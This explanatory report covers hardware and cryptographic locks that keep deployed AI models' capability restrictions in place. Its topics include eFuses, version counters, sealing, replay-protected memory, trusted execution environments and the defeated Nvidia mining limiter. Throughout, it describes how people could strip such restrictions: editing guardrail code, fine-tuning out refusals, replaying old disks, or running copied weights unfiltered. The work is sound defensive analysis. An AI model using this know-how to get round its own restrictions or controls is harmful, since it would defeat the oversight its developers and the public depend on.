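# Tamper-evident locks on the capabilities of deployed AI systems

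## What a capability lock is and what it has to protect

A capability lock is a restriction on what a released AI system can or will do, together with a mechanism that limits who can change the restriction or shows that somebody has changed it. The restriction alone, called a capability restriction, may be a blocked subject, a withheld tool such as web access, or a cap on how much computation the system performs. "Capability lock" is a working label because the field has no established term. Most of the evidence on how to build one comes from hardware security, proposals for governing AI chips, and confidential computing, which aims to process data on a machine without letting the machine's administrator read the data.

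Some deployed AI systems already have capability restrictions. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the general version, sends certain requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) also describes the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as two configurations of one model.

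A member of the public who uses Fable 5 has no switch that turns it into Mythos 5. Anthropic must have one, or it could not offer both, so inside the company the rerouting is presumably closer to a setting, meaning a restriction that an administrator can change by editing a configuration. A company can promise not to change the setting. That promise has some force, because the company has contracts and a reputation to lose, but outsiders cannot check from day to day whether it is being kept. A restriction is a lock against a particular person if changing it would require something that person lacks, such as a secret key or a laboratory, or would leave a trace that someone else can find. The same filter can therefore be a lock against one party and a setting for another.

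### One model, two machines

Suppose a developer trains a language model with substantial knowledge of biology and adds a biology filter. The filter is a second, smaller model that scans every request and draft answer and blocks those that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The developer sells the same model and filter in two forms. The cloud service runs in a data centre, and customers reach it over the network. The appliance is a sealed server for customers who want to run the system in their own building, such as a research hospital that does not want patient records to leave the premises.

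| Party | Role | In the cloud service | In the appliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and writes the filter | The AI company | The AI company |
| Chip maker | Designs the processor and installs its first keys | A chip company | A chip company |
| Operator | Runs the model as a service | The AI company, or a cloud firm it hires | The hospital's IT department |
| Device owner | Physically possesses the hardware | The data centre's owner, often the operator | The hospital |
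| User | Sends the requests | The hospital's researchers | The hospital's researchers |
| Outside verifier | Checks that the filter is still in place | The hospital, an auditor or a regulator | The developer, an auditor or a regulator |

As a cloud customer, the hospital may want proof that the operator has not quietly weakened or tightened the filter. If it instead owns an appliance, it has the machine in a locked room for years, and the developer is the one who wants proof. Engineers are less familiar with this second situation. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that much past work on chip security aimed to protect users' privacy and secrets, whereas enforcing rules on AI chips means treating users as possible attackers.

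### Where the restriction sits

A developer can build the biology restriction into the model's weights, the numbers (usually billions) that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers. It might train the model to refuse, or leave certain material out of the training data. An attacker then has to change the weights, which in practice means fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples. This requires a copy of the weights and fairly little computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the computation of the original training. The estimate covers every kind of fine-tuning and comes from a debate about regulatory thresholds, so it is only a rough guide to the computation needed to remove a refusal, though that task is unlikely to be among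 the most demanding. Restoring knowledge that the developer left out is harder, because the attacker must also find the missing material. Ansari adds that nobody can recall or patch a model's weights once the developer has published them openly.

The biology filter in the example, like the rerouting in Fable 5, is instead in guardrail code around the model. An attacker can bypass the filter without changing the weights by editing the program that calls it, raising the threshold at which it blocks, or copying the weights to another machine and running them without it. Because copied weights can run without the filter, a guardrail needs secure storage for the weights as well as for its own code.

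A cleverly worded request that gets past the filter is a separate kind of failure from tampering. The attacker has altered nothing, so a lock has nothing to prevent or reveal. A lock can keep a restriction in place, but it can't make a bad filter work better.

Restrictions can also be built into lower levels of the machine, where they depend on basic cryptography. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and if the procedure is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Two people can therefore check whether their copies of an enormous model match by comparing hashes. To create a digital signature, an approver signs the file's hash with a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm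 that the private key's holder approved exactly this file, but not that the file deserved approval.

Some part of the machine has to carry out these checks, and an attacker could replace that part too. The checks therefore start from a root of trust, a small piece of hardware and code that the rest of the system assumes is correct. In secure boot, the root of trust checks the signature on the first program before running it, that program checks the next one, and so on until the whole system is running. The device runs only code signed with a key it accepts. Ansari describes this arrangement on Nvidia's H100 AI processor. The manufacturer permanently fuses keys into the chip, and secure boot verifies the signature on the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware. Nvidia designed these features for cloud customers who share machines. Citing a study by the research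 organisation RAND, Ansari notes that they do not protect the processor's own operation from physical attack.

With such a foundation, a chip maker can place a restriction in the firmware or in the circuits themselves. To remove it, an attacker must obtain the signing key, find a flaw in the checking code, or physically alter the silicon. These restrictions are blunt, because a chip can count operations or limit how many other chips it exchanges data with, but it cannot distinguish a question about viruses from a recipe. In the appliance, the chip could protect the biology filter only indirectly, by blocking a software package from starting unless the developer has signed the model and the filter together.

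Secure boot controls which software starts, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects software while it runs. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the rest of the machine should be unable to read or alter. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them, which keeps them safe even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. The guide also relays one vendor's claim that TEEs are tamper-proof against physical access, but there is good reason to doubt this because, according to Ansari's survey, confidential-computing systems generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a simpler cryptographic module, which only encrypts, signs and checks signatures, may be enough for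 some purposes and is easier to secure, though even a module that works correctly gives an untrustworthy output if its input is corrupted.

Finally, a restriction can be placed in a licence that the device owner must keep renewing. O'Gara and colleagues discuss AI chips that work only while they hold a valid licence, a small signed file that permits a certain amount of use. Ansari reports a version from RAND in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out. Unlike other restrictions, which last until somebody removes them, this one takes capability away if nobody renews the licence.

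An attacker needs the issuer's private key to forge a licence. Reusing an old licence fails if each new one carries a higher number and the chip rejects any number lower than the last it accepted. Copying a licence to a second chip fails if the licence names the device it belongs to. O'Gara and colleagues also consider the surrounding parts exposed: the meter that counts use, the circuit that slows the chip down, and the memory that holds the device's identity and the issuer's public key. An attacker who could replace that public key with their own could issue licences at will.

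### Resistant, evident, responsive

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the capabilities and budget to tamper with it. Engineers rarely claim this, and the weaker terms describe what devices achieve.

A tamper-resistant device is hard to alter. A household safe, for example, will stop a burglar who has ten minutes and a crowbar, but not a locksmith who has an afternoon. O'Gara and colleagues define a device as tamper-resistant if the cost of altering it exceeds the budgets of some attackers but not all.

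A tamper-evident device shows when it has been altered, even if altering it is easy. Anyone can break the shrink band around the neck of a medicine bottle with a thumbnail. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Tamper-evident packaging requirements for over-the-counter (OTC) human drug products*, such a package must have an indicator or barrier that, if breached or missing, can reasonably be expected to give consumers visible evidence of tampering. The label must also name this feature in a place that stays legible after the seal is gone, because otherwise a buyer who finds a bottle without a band could not know that it ever had one. The US drug regulator, the FDA (1998), gave manufacturers until November 2000 to change "tamper-resistant" on their labels to "tamper-evident".

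A tamper-responsive device (O'Gara and colleagues write "tamper-respondent") disables itself or erases its secrets when someone breaks in. The card terminal in a shop is a familiar example. The PCI Security Standards Council's standard for these terminals, *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements, v6.1* (2022), requires a terminal to become inoperable at once and erase its sensitive data when someone drills into it, opens its cover or splits its casing. Version 7.0 has since replaced that text, and the Council now makes some allowance for keys that survive a break-in, provided that the terminal uses forward secrecy (so that a stolen key does not decrypt earlier traffic) and that extracting the key would destroy the processor that uses it.

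A lock that responds to tampering can also be triggered by mistake. A terminal that wipes itself in error inconveniences one shopkeeper, but the effects can be wider in a cluster of thousands of AI chips, where O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alerts could disrupt work.

Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone looks at it. In *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, Appel (2011) studied the numbered seals on New Jersey's voting machines, after serving as an expert witness in a lawsuit over them. He argues that for a seal to work, officials must record which number went on which machine, protect those records, and inspect the seals at the right times with staff who know what each type looks like after an attack. They also need a procedure for acting on a bad finding, because "otherwise the inspection is useless". According to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting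 machines, 2004-2008*, pollworkers had failed to write down the seal numbers about half the time in dozens of precinct reports that a colleague of Appel's obtained through an open-records request. Appel also notes that someone with no skill can cast doubt on an honest election by cutting the seals and touching nothing else.

The value of tamper evidence also depends on the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale of adversaries that runs from those who spend little and greatly fear discovery, through those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, to those who spend heavily and do not care who finds out. A seal deters only attackers who mind being caught. Ansari nevertheless argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for hardware that governments might attack, on the model of international nuclear inspections. A state laboratory can defeat the protection on a single chip,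 but doing so thousands of times is economically implausible, and any attack is meant to leave traces for inspectors to find.

That argument works better for a cap on computation than for the biology filter. Someone who wants a large amount of forbidden computation has to defeat many chips, but opening a single appliance may be enough to get the unfiltered model, because a stolen copy of the weights will run on any suitable machine. Appel observes that finding a tampered voting machine is much more useful before officials certify the result than after. Similarly, finding a tampered filter is much more useful before anyone reads the answer it should have blocked.

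### Who can change it, and who would notice

Appel counts a physical lock or seal as protection if it slows an intruder significantly or makes later discovery significantly likely. Applying this test to AI systems means asking, for every mechanism, who can change the restriction and who would notice.

If the cloud service has a filter but no lock, the operator's engineers can change the filter, quite possibly without anyone outside the company noticing. The hospital can change the appliance's filter if it can defeat the start-up checks. The developer would find out only if the machine sends it a trustworthy report of its software (remote attestation) or if someone inspects the machine. In both forms, the developer can also change the filter openly, because it holds the signing key. An update that removes the filter would carry a valid signature, pass secure boot and leave the appliance's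 seal intact.

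## One-way hardware settings: fuses and version counters

Secure boot depends on facts that an attacker must not be able to edit, chiefly which signing key the device accepts and which old software versions it should no longer run. If the hospital's appliance kept these facts on an ordinary disk, anyone able to write to the disk could replace the key with their own. Chip makers usually keep them in eFuses instead, which are bits on the chip that can be programmed only once. According to Espressif's *eFuse Manager*, a guide to the company's microcontrollers, an eFuse programmed to 1 cannot go back to 0.

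### How a bit becomes permanent

In its original form, an eFuse is a thin strip of metal or silicon that joins two points in a circuit. To blow it, the chip drives an unusually large current through the strip. The current pushes atoms along the strip until a gap opens, an effect called electromigration. The chip reads an intact strip as 0 and a broken one as 1.

An antifuse does not conduct at first, because a very thin insulating layer separates its two conductors. A high voltage breaks through the layer and leaves a permanent conducting path. Electrically this is the reverse of a fuse, but software reads either one as a bit that can change from 0 to 1 once. Technical documents often use "fuse" for both.

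Fuses hold very little data. The Espressif chip in that guide has 11 blocks of 256 bits, or about 350 bytes, which is enough to record a fact about the biology filter but far too small to store the filter itself. Microchip's *Holding Registers* lists what another chip stores in its fuses, including a unique identity number, a 384-bit public key for checking start-up code, and a 255-bit counter that guards against old versions. Some makers burn in only a hash of the accepted key. The full key can then be stored on the disk, because the chip can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the fuses.

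Makers also burn a fuse to close the debug port, a connection that lets factory engineers stop the processor and inspect or change what it is doing. An open debug port would let an attacker bypass every other check. Espressif's fuse list, in a copy hosted by Ac6, includes a bit that disables the port. A maker can also keep a way to regain access. Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design from the industry group CHIPS Alliance, has fuses that store the hash of a secret token that authorises debugging during manufacture.

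### A locked boot, step by step

Suppose the appliance's processor has a key hash and a row of version fuses. When someone switches the machine on:

1. The processor runs the boot ROM, a small program that the chip maker fixed permanently into the silicon.
2. The boot ROM reads the key hash from the fuses. It then hashes the public key that came with the software package and stops if the two hashes differ.
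3. It uses that public key to check the developer's signature on the package. The signature also covers the package's version number.
4. It counts the blown version fuses and compares the count with the version number.
5. It runs the package if every check has passed, and otherwise refuses.

The device runs a package only if the package's signature verifies under the accepted key and *v* ≥ *n*, where *v* is the package's version and *n* is the number of blown version fuses.

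The second condition is needed because a version's signature stays valid after a newer version is released. Suppose the developer signs version 2 and later finds a bug that lets anyone on the hospital network turn off the biology filter. Version 3 fixes the bug, but someone who wants the unfiltered model could reinstall version 2, which still has a valid signature, and use the bug. Rollback protection prevents this because, with three fuses blown, the boot ROM rejects any version below 3. The signature has to cover the version number, since otherwise an attacker could write "3" on the old package.

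CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* applies this rule in Caliptra and separates a release's version from the minimum it specifies for the chip to record. A device can run version 10 while its fuses record a minimum of 7, which leaves versions 7 to 9 available if version 10 has problems. The company deploying the device chooses when to commit to a new minimum. Espressif's *Rollback and Anti-Rollback* describes a similar safeguard, in which the device records the new minimum only after the new firmware has been marked valid, so the firmware has time to test itself first.

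The fuses directly protect only the first part of the chain. On Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers that run AI models inside robots and other machines, the boot ROM uses the fused key hash to check the early start-up code. Nvidia's *Secure Boot* explains that this scheme ends at the bootloader, which loads the operating system and checks later software against a separate set of keys. For the fuses to protect a biology filter, a developer would have to make sure that every link between the boot ROM and the filter performed its check.

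### Counting with fuses

Version counters blow one more fuse at each step (0000, 0001, 0011, 0111) because a blown fuse can't be reset, and an ordinary binary counter has to reset a bit to go from 1 (01) to 2 (10). As a result, 16 version fuses can record only 16 increases, while 16 bits of ordinary memory can hold 65,536 different numbers. Each increase revokes every version below the new minimum. After the 16th, the device still refuses versions below 16, but if version 16 is flawed, the developer has no fuse left to revoke it.

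A developer can make the fuses last by raising the minimum version only when an old version is dangerous. CHIPS Alliance considers exhaustion rare for this reason, and Caliptra sets aside 128 bits for its main firmware version. Redundancy also uses up fuses. A fuse is far more likely to get stuck at 0 than to flip to 1 by itself, and a stuck fuse would lower the recorded minimum. CHIPS Alliance therefore recommends storing three copies of each bit and having the chip treat the bit as blown if any copy reads 1, so 16 revocations take 48 fuses.

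### Encoding a restriction so that it can only tighten

A designer could use the same kind of bit for capability restrictions. For example, the appliance could leave the factory with eight unblown fuses, each of which removes a permission when blown.

| Fuse, counted from the right | Permission removed when blown |
|---|---|
| 1 | Searching the web |
| 2 | Running programs that the model has written |
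| 3 | Sending files outside the hospital |
| 4 | Further training on the hospital's data |
| 5 | Linking to other appliances |
| 6 | Using protein-design software |
| 7 | Answering specialist questions about pathogens |
| 8 | Using the debug port |

The row starts as 00000000, with everything allowed. If the developer removes web search and file sending, it becomes 00000101. It can later become 00010101, which also stops the appliance linking to others, but it can never become 00000100, because that would restore web search. A row *S* can change into a row *T* only if every 1 in *S* is also a 1 in *T*. The eight fuses have 256 possible combinations, but any one appliance can go through at most eight changes, because each change removes at least one capability. An attacker who learns to blow fuses can sabotage the appliance but cannot expand what it is allowed to do.

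This guarantee depends on the encoding. Suppose the designer instead stores an access level as a three-bit binary number, where 0 permits only textbook biology and 7 permits everything. An appliance at level 1 has the row 001. Blowing one more fuse gives 011 or 101, which raises it to level 3 or level 5, and nobody can take it down to level 0. Nvidia describes the same limit for its own fuses, where a value of 1 can become 3 or 5, but not 4. The designer could reverse the scale so that higher numbers are stricter. Blowing a fuse would then always tighten the restriction, but an appliance at level 1 could never move to level 2, because changing 001 to 010 would require restoring a blown fuse.

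Some chips have fuses that weaken protection when blown. Espressif's chips can encrypt the flash memory that stores their software, and on one of them a three-bit fuse field controls the encryption. According to the fuse list hosted by Ac6, encryption is on when one or three bits are set and off when none or two are, so blowing a second fuse turns encryption off again. This is presumably meant to help engineers during product development, but someone who can blow fuses on a finished product can use it too. Caliptra has a single fuse that turns off rollback protection altogether. CHIPS Alliance keeps it for compatibility and warns manufacturers never to set it on production devices.

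Even if a version counter can only raise the minimum allowed version, it matters who can blow its fuses. An attacker who could burn them freely might push the minimum above every version in existence, and the device would then refuse to run anything. Nvidia's Jetson boards have a security-mode fuse that, once set, blocks most further burning. In Caliptra, only the boot ROM burns version fuses. It does so before any replaceable software has started, and only when a package whose signature it has checked requests it.

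Fuses cannot impose a temporary restriction. If the developer wants to suspend web search for a month while it investigates a problem, it needs rewritable storage with its own protection. A blown fuse may also have no effect by itself. Some circuits, such as a debug port, can read a fuse directly, but the restriction on pathogen questions works only if software correctly reads fuse 7 and passes the result to the filter.

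### A fuse that records tampering

Samsung uses a fuse mainly as evidence. The Knox warranty bit in its phones and tablets is a single eFuse that starts at 0. According to Samsung's *Hardware-Backed Security*, the start-up process sets the bit when it finds an unsigned kernel (the core of the operating system) or finds that a critical security feature has been disabled. Reinstalling Samsung's own software does not clear it. An employer can therefore tell that a phone once ran unapproved software, even if the phone looks normal now.

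The bit makes the phone tamper-evident. The owner can still install another operating system, but anyone holding the phone can read the bit on a warning screen before the system starts, and the phone can report its state to a remote service. The bit also makes part of the phone tamper-responsive. The phone uses the bit's value when it decrypts certain stored keys, so once the value changes, those keys and the data they protect become inaccessible. According to Samsung's *Knox Platform for Enterprise frequently asked questions*, existing work areas stay locked permanently, nobody can create new ones, and services such as Samsung Pay stop working. Almost everything else works as before.

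The bit records only what Samsung's checks detect. An intruder who exploits a flaw in approved software may never load an unsigned kernel, so the bit could stay at 0. Someone could also get a clean bit by replacing the phone's main circuit board, which Samsung says is the only way to get one back. The new board has a new fuse, but it does not bring back the locked data. An inspector relying on a similar fuse in the hospital's appliance would need a record of which chip the developer originally shipped, much as election officials need a record of which seal went on which voting machine.

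### The mining limiter that Nvidia undid

The best-documented failure of a capability restriction on widely sold processors involved cryptocurrency mining on graphics cards, which belong to the same family of chips used for AI models. In early 2021 these cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, which meant computing enormous numbers of hashes in return for payment. Nvidia wanted the cards to reach people who play video games, so it announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for its new RTX 3060, the program through which a computer controls the card, would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. It also launched a separate line of processors for miners.

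The buyer of an RTX 3060 owned the card, had unlimited time with it, and could make money by removing its cryptocurrency mining limiter, so Nvidia needed a lock. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, the company believed that users could not remove the limiter because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

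The limiter lasted less than a month. In March Nvidia posted a test driver for software developers, and owners found that installing it restored most of the card's mining speed. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reported measurements by the German site HardwareLuxx, in which a card that had previously reached at most 21.7 million hashes per second reached over 41 million. A more laborious method, which used a modified driver and firmware, gave only 35 million.

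Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. The company withdrew the driver, but copies were already on other websites. In a computer with several cards, the driver lifted the limit only on the primary one. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* describes the workarounds needed to lift it on more cards, including dummy plugs that imitate a monitor. These were a nuisance for large mining operations, but hardly a serious obstacle.

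If the handshake worked as Nvidia described, nobody had to break it, because the driver really was Nvidia's and a check on where software comes from should accept it. A fused key hash also restricts whose code can run without restricting what that code does, so the appliance would accept an unfiltered test build that the developer had signed by mistake.

Nvidia's repair seems to have used rollback protection. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, reported that cards shipping from mid-May would need a newer driver and would not work with the faulty one. Nvidia did not explain how. Smith's educated guess was that it had blown one or two eFuses on the new cards to block old firmware, so that the newer firmware would require the newer driver, which would enforce the limit. The repair did not affect cards already sold, whose owners could keep the driver they had.

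Version fuses cannot make an owner update. The minimum version goes up only when the device starts a newer package that is set to raise it, and an owner who prefers the old behaviour can decline the update. A hospital that liked version 2 of the appliance could run it for years. To force the change, the developer would need something that expires, such as a licence.

Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that Nvidia was extending the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. A mining program called NBMiner then partly bypassed the limiter, recovering about 70% of full speed. About a year after the limiter's introduction, the company NiceHash recovered full speed on at least one model. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports 117 million hashes per second on an RTX 3080 Ti, up from 85 to 88 million.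 The earlier figure is about three quarters of full speed, so it probably reflects the partial bypass rather than the limiter's full effect. Some owners of other models saw no improvement. The attack required only a card and a mining program, with no soldering or laboratory equipment.

Finally, Nvidia appears to have removed the restriction in a routine driver update without announcing it. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported in October that driver 522.25 had no limiter and that the release notes did not mention this. The evidence was one owner's test, in which an RTX 3080 Ti ran at 112 million hashes per second, twice its usual rate. The limiter mattered little by then, because Ethereum had just switched to a system that does not need mining. But if the report is right, outsiders learned of the removal only because an owner tested a card.

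### What irreversibility costs

A lock that nobody can reverse also makes its maker's mistakes permanent. The boot ROM is the hardest case because the chip maker cannot change it after manufacture. If its signature check has a flaw that lets unsigned code through, every chip of that design will always have the flaw. Version fuses don't help, because the faulty boot ROM is also the program that reads them.

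Errors in the version counter are less severe. CHIPS Alliance states that nobody can undo a minimum raised by mistake, and that recovery requires a new release whose version is at least as high. For some components, its specification rejects a release's request to set the minimum above its own version, so a typing error cannot raise the minimum to a version that does not exist yet. The counter also stays with the machine, so if the hospital sells its appliance, the buyer inherits the minimum.

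Keys are a bigger worry. If the fuses accept only one key and the developer loses the private half, nobody can sign another update, even to fix bugs. If a thief copies the private half, the thief can sign packages that every appliance will accept, and the developer cannot erase the key's hash from the fuses. Spare keys reduce both risks. Nvidia's Jetson Thor boards accept any of 16 keys, the first 15 of which are revocable, so a company can retire a stolen key and switch to another. The sixteenth cannot be revoked, so a company would be wise to store it especially securely.

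One-way settings can also harm device owners. In January 2026 the phone maker OnePlus reportedly added hardware rollback protection in a software update. Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) warned that installing it would permanently block older official software, existing unofficial systems and most methods of reviving a dead phone. Some enthusiasts then tried to downgrade, and their phones would no longer start, according to Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026). The change closed off old security holes for ordinary users, most of whom never downgrade a phone. But a routine update had removed an option that other owners thought they had, and trying to use it could leave them with a phone that no longer worked.

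OnePlus answered that it had only "temporarily paused" downgrades and would restore them in its next regular update. A company can do this even after phones have blown version fuses, because the fuse check compares only version numbers. The company can give its old software a new version number above the minimum and sign it again. It is unclear whether OnePlus planned to do this, but any holder of the signing key could. A developer that had blown fuses to retire a permissive version of the appliance's software could bring back the same behaviour under a higher number, and the boot ROM would run it.

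## Secure storage for weights and restrictions

A chip's fuses hold only a few hundred bytes, so the appliance stores the rest of its data on an ordinary disk that somebody at the hospital could remove, copy or edit. The disk holds several gigabytes of model weights, the biology filter, and a restriction file that lists the subjects to block and the tools the model may use. The developer can encrypt the weights, but the appliance has to decrypt them whenever it starts, so it needs access to the key. If the key is on the same disk, anyone who copies the disk can decrypt the weights.

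### A key that depends on the software

With sealing, the appliance never has to store that key, because the chip recomputes it at each start from two inputs. One is a device secret, a random number that the maker builds into the chip and ordinary software cannot read. The other is a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and data the machine has loaded.

The machine builds up the measurement one file at a time. Before using a file, it hashes the file, joins the result to the measurement so far, and hashes the pair:

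*m*(new) = H( *m*(old) ‖ H(file) )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final measurement *m* depends on every file and the order in which the files were loaded, and a later file cannot cancel the effect of an earlier one. The chip then computes the sealing key *K* = KDF(*s*, *m*), where *s* is the device secret. KDF is a key derivation function, a fixed procedure that gives an unrelated key if either input changes at all.

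When someone switches on the appliance:

1. Secure boot runs as usual, but each program also adds the next one to the measurement before starting it.
2. The last of these programs measures the biology filter and the restriction file.
3. The chip computes *K*.
4. The appliance uses *K* to decrypt a small file containing a second key, the weights key.
5. It uses the weights key to decrypt the weights, and the model starts.

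Suppose an administrator edits the restriction file so that the filter ignores pathogens. The edit changes the file's hash, and therefore *m* and *K*, so step 4 fails. The machine may still run, but it has no usable model. Moving the disk to another server also fails, because the other server has a different device secret. Secure boot alone would be weaker, since someone could remove the disk and read the weights on another computer.

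Sealing controls only whether the weights can be opened. The measurement describes each file as it was when the machine loaded it, so it does not change if an intruder later alters the running filter in memory. The approved software also has the key to the weights while it runs, so a flaw in that software could leak the key.

An approved change breaks the seal just as a forbidden one does. If the developer replaces restriction file 6 with file 7, which blocks one more subject, the measurement changes and the appliance can no longer open the model. Someone has to reseal the weights key, which means encrypting it again so that it opens under the new measurement. The developer knows every file in the update, so it can calculate the new measurement in advance and sign it. The design uses two keys so that resealing means encrypting only a key of perhaps 32 bytes instead of gigabytes of weights.

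Who does the resealing depends on the hardware. Some security chips store a key with the measurements that must be present before they release it, so the running software can seal the weights key to a future state before it restarts. A chip that computes keys only for its current state does not allow this, because any program could otherwise obtain another program's key. The updated appliance might then have to prove to the developer what software it is running and get the weights key again.

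A designer can avoid resealing by making *K* depend on who signed the software instead of on the exact files. Every version the developer has signed can then open the weights, including old versions with looser restrictions.

### Restoring an old restriction file

Sealing to the exact files does not prevent the use of old versions either. Suppose the administrator copies the whole disk while file 6 is in force, lets the appliance update to file 7, and then restores the copy. The old software, restriction file and sealed key all match one another, so the chip computes the same *K* as before and the weights open. This attack, called a replay, requires no forgery. It works because neither the device secret nor the measurement records time.

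Version fuses could record that file 6 is out of date, but a developer that tightened the restrictions every week would use up 16 fuses in four months. The appliance needs a record that it can update but an attacker cannot roll back. Many phones and embedded computers have such a record in their flash storage, called a Replay Protected Memory Block. It contains a 32-byte authentication key, a 4-byte write counter and a small data area. The manufacturer writes the key once, and nobody can read it back. Anyone can read the counter, but only a successful write changes it.

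The secure part of the processor has a copy of the same key. To write to the memory, it sends the new data, the current counter value and an authentication code, which is a short string computed from the message and the key. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid code. The memory accepts the write only if the code is valid and the counter value in the message equals its own. It then adds 1 to its counter.

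Suppose the data area stores the number and hash of the restriction file in force, and the counter is at 41.

| Event | Counter value in the message | Counter value in the memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The appliance records file 6 | 41 | 41 | Accepted, and the counter becomes 42 |
| The appliance records file 7 | 42 | 42 | Accepted, and the counter becomes 43 |
| An attacker resends the message for file 6 | 41 | 43 | Rejected, because the counter value is old |
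| The attacker changes 41 to 43 in that message | 43 | 43 | Rejected, because the code no longer matches |

If the administrator now restores the old disk, the software on it reads the record, finds that file 7 should be in force, and stops before it decrypts the weights. An attacker could also try to record an old reply from the memory and play it back, so the processor puts a fresh random number in each request, and the memory includes that number in its authenticated reply.

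A 4-byte counter allows about 4.3 billion writes, so running out is not a practical concern. The scheme works only if every approved version of the software checks the record, including the version on the restored disk. Anyone who takes over the secure software can write any record. An owner can also stop file 7 from reaching the appliance, just as they can decline an update that would blow a version fuse.

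### Fitting a model into secure memory

Models are much larger than keys and restriction records. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a model from inside a TEE while the model runs outside it. The paper puts the secure memory of a phone-class TEE at 10 to 32 MB. A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 4 bits, takes up about 4 GB (8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes), which is 125 to 400 times as much. If the model has 32 layers of similar size, even one layer takes about 125 MB.

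A developer can still run the whole model in a small TEE by loading the weights in pieces. But a typical language model uses nearly all its weights for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a 32 MB area would need at least 125 loads per token. Zhang and colleagues describe the repeated copying and switching between secure and normal modes as a substantial overhead. Data-centre hardware is much better suited, because some AI processors have TEEs that can hold an entire model. These TEEs were uncommon until recently. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) compared ten AI chips and listed a TEE for only two, Nvidia's H100 and H200.

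Another option is to protect only part of the model. The appliance could keep some of the weights in the TEE and run the rest in ordinary memory, so that a copy of the exposed part would not work by itself. An attacker would then have to train a replacement for the missing part. The difficulty depends on what is missing, but being able to request any number of correct outputs from the appliance would make it easier. A designer might protect a small add-on that contains specialist knowledge. With 40 million parameters at 4 bits each, it would take up 20 MB and might just fit in a phone's TEE. This assumes that the developer can keep the knowledge out of the other weights, which is hard to guarantee.

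The cheapest option is to protect only the keys and the restriction record. This protects against theft of a disk or a switched-off machine. But the running appliance decrypts the weights into ordinary memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can copy them. The biology filter is also a model, so its weights are exposed in the same way. At 300 million parameters and 4 bits each, they would take up 150 MB of memory.

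Protecting only the keys would be too weak for the appliance, because the lock has to withstand tampering by the hospital's own administrators. The developer would want the model and the filter inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which in practice requires a data-centre processor. The processor would still be vulnerable to physical attacks.

### When the weights get out

Sealing and the write counter don't protect decrypted weights once someone copies them to another machine. A digital signature would reveal any change to the weights, but a thief can still run the copy by loading it with software that skips the signature check. A hash can identify an exact copy, but even slight fine-tuning changes the hash, so it can no longer be used to trace the model's origin.

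Clifford and colleagues tried to make copied weights useless on unauthorised hardware. In their "hard lock", the developer scrambles the weights with a key derived from a physical fingerprint of the authorised chip, and the chip unscrambles them when it loads the model. This resembles sealing, except that the key depends only on the hardware, so the lock does not show which restriction file is in force.

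They tested this on a small image classifier that sorts pictures into ten categories. It was 95.4% accurate with the right fingerprint, the same as before locking, and 10% accurate with a wrong one, which is no better than guessing. Unscrambling took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time each time the model was loaded and did not slow it down afterwards.

The fingerprints varied greatly in quality. One came from the number of clock cycles a graphics card takes to do repeated additions, and it has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. At the measured time per guess, trying them all on the small classifier would take between 4 and 33 days on one processor, although Clifford and colleagues expect guessing to take longer for larger models. The value also identifies a chip design, not an individual card. An RTX 3090 and an RTX A6000 gave the same fingerprint, so an owner of either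 card has the key to a model locked to the other.

A better fingerprint is the pattern that appears in a chip's memory when the chip powers up. Tiny manufacturing differences make this pattern distinctive, and it can provide more than 256 bits, far too many to guess. However, the pattern has an estimated error rate of 5%, so the chip must correct errors before using it as a key.

Clifford and colleagues also tested soft locks, which leave the weights readable but make them work badly, or slowly, on unauthorised hardware. These use differences in how chips handle compressed models. One type involves pruning, which means setting some of a model's weights to zero to save work. The developer fine-tunes the model to minimise

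*L*(*p*₁) + *λ*(*ε* − *L*(*p*₂))²

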